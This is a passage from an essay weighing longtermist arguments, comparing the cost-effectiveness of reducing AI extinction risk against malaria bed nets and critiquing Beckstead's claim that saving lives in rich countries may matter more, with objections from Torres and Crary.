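The case for reducing AI risk may not depend on the value of the far future. If a catastrophe happened within decades, most of the people it killed would be people who are already alive today. 80,000 Hours accepts that people can support work on extinction risk without being longtermists, and reports that some consider this work the most effective way to save lives in the present generation.

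We can test this with Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $4,000 per life saved by bed nets. The world has about 8 billion people, so cutting the chance that everyone dies by one in a million saves 8,000 of them in expectation. Saving 8,000 lives with nets would cost $32 million. If an AI project could make that cut for less than $32 million, it would save more present lives per dollar than the nets. If we also count 100 trillion future lives, the project would save more lives per dollar than the nets at any cost below $400 billion.

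| Cost of a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk | Better than bed nets for people alive today? | Better if 100 trillion future lives also count? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Yes | Yes |
| $1 billion | No | Yes |
| $1 trillion | No | No |

These simplified figures assume that nets keep saving lives at the same price however many people buy, and they don't account for a child saved from malaria usually having more years left than an average person. But they show that Beckstead's account of the future affects the decision at $1 billion and not at $10 million, where someone who rejects the whole account should still fund the project.

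Considering the far future also makes dangers that wouldn't kill many people now more important. 80,000 Hours gives the examples of bad values becoming permanent and poor rules for governing space, which people might ignore completely if they considered only the present generation. Similarly, if an AI system helped a government keep power indefinitely, people living under that government now would suffer, but most of the harm would fall on people born later.

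### A life saved in a rich or a poor country

The dissertation's best-known passage is probably on page 11, where Beckstead gives examples of how his thesis might change our priorities. By ordinary humanitarian standards, he says, saving a life in a rich country is about as important as saving one in a poor country. But rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers, so saving a life there may have larger ripple effects. He had therefore come to find it more plausible that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country.

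The passage is about the further consequences of saving someone, and Beckstead doesn't say that the lives of richer people are worth more in themselves. On page 72 he returns to the example and says only that the ripple effects in poor countries "may be" substantially smaller.

Other things are rarely equal, though. Suppose it costs $4,000 to save a life in a poor country and $400,000 in a rich one. A donor with $400,000 can save a hundred people in the poor country or one in the rich country. Even if saving the person in the rich country affects the future ten times as much as saving one person in the poor country, saving the hundred has ten times the total effect. (The $400,000 and the factor of ten are invented.) The passage supports giving to the rich country only if the difference in ripple effects is greater than the difference in cost.

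A more serious difficulty is that larger ripple effects are not necessarily better. Beckstead's reasons, innovation and productivity, are reasons to expect faster development, but he accepts that faster development might make extinction more likely. If it did, the extra innovation from saving a life in a rich country would count against saving that life. He needs to show that the effects are good before he can treat their size as a reason to save one person over another.

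The reasoning also applies within countries. On page 71 Beckstead says that some people aren't productive members of society and that helping them may have limited ripple effects, though he adds that it's often hard to know in advance who they will be. On page 4 he suggests that hospice care does less for the far future than improving people's computers. Anyone who used ripple effects to choose between rich and poor countries would have the same reason to put the young before the old, or the healthy before the chronically ill.

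Beckstead accepts that, by standards that don't favour our species, reducing the suffering of animals on factory farms would be extremely important. His lower ranking of it depends on the claim that it has little effect on the far future. That may be true of giving animals anaesthetics, another of his examples (p. 4). It is less clearly true of a campaign that changes how people think about animals, since Beckstead lists spreading humanitarian values as a promising way to create trajectory changes (p. 8). 80,000 Hours suggests that advocacy for farmed animals could help in this way, by making humanity less likely to carry factory farming into the future on a larger scale.

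Beckstead's later grants didn't follow either passage very closely. By 2017 his largest investments in science included Target Malaria, which was researching how to eliminate malaria by genetically altering mosquitoes, and Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based alternatives to animal products. He told Wiblin that animal welfare was "super important", and recommended malaria work to people who felt more responsible for those alive today.

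### Justice and present need

The writer Émile P. Torres, a persistent critic of longtermism, has often cited the page 11 passage as an example of what longtermism can lead to. Torres objects that longtermists would put the lives of people in rich countries ahead of those in poor ones for the sake of an imagined future. The philosopher Alice Crary argues more broadly that longtermism draws attention away from present suffering and the social and economic arrangements that cause it.

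One reply is that Beckstead's claim is empirical and tentative. He never says that donors should abandon poor countries, and he pledged half his own income to fighting poverty. The pledge is good evidence about his attitude to the global poor, but it doesn't improve the reasoning on page 11. He also says that he finds the claim more plausible than he used to, so it isn't merely hypothetical.

Beckstead also explicitly sets justice aside (p. 9). This matters because many poor countries are poor partly as a result of colonial rule. If a rich country owes a poor one compensation, it can't cancel the debt by showing that the money would produce more innovation at home. Beckstead can agree with this, since his thesis is only about which outcomes are better. He also suggests limiting how much morality requires people to sacrifice if doing what is best would demand too much of the present generation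 (p. 64).

That reply answers the objection to the dissertation, but a foundation can't leave justice aside when it decides whom to help. To use page 11 as a guide to giving, it would need to argue separately that the expected gain to the future outweighs its duties to people in poverty. Greaves and MacAskill can't use Beckstead's reply as easily, because they argue that strong longtermism also holds for what people ought to do.

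80,000 Hours gives three answers to people who think present needs should come first. First, preventing a catastrophe would also benefit people alive today. Second, if people took impartiality seriously, they would spend far more on the world's poorest people as well as on future generations. Third, prioritizing any cause takes resources from other good ones. The first answer is strong where the danger is near and the work is cheap enough, as in the top row of the table. The second describes how people would spend money in a better world, which doesn't help a donor who has to choose now. The third is true, but it doesn't show that future people have as strong a claim on us as someone dying of malaria.

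Because 80,000 Hours is uncertain about the moral questions, it favours the present generation more than it would on the numbers alone, and it says it would be happy to see more people working for the global poor and farmed animals. It also rejects doing something that seems very wrong in order to have a larger impact.

Neither Torres's objection nor Crary's refutes Beckstead's main argument, which doesn't use the comparison between rich and poor countries as a premise. Someone could completely reject the comparison on page 11 and still think that a small cut in extinction risk does more good than doubling the value of this century. The objections are stronger against people who treat a ranking of outcomes as a complete guide to what they should do.
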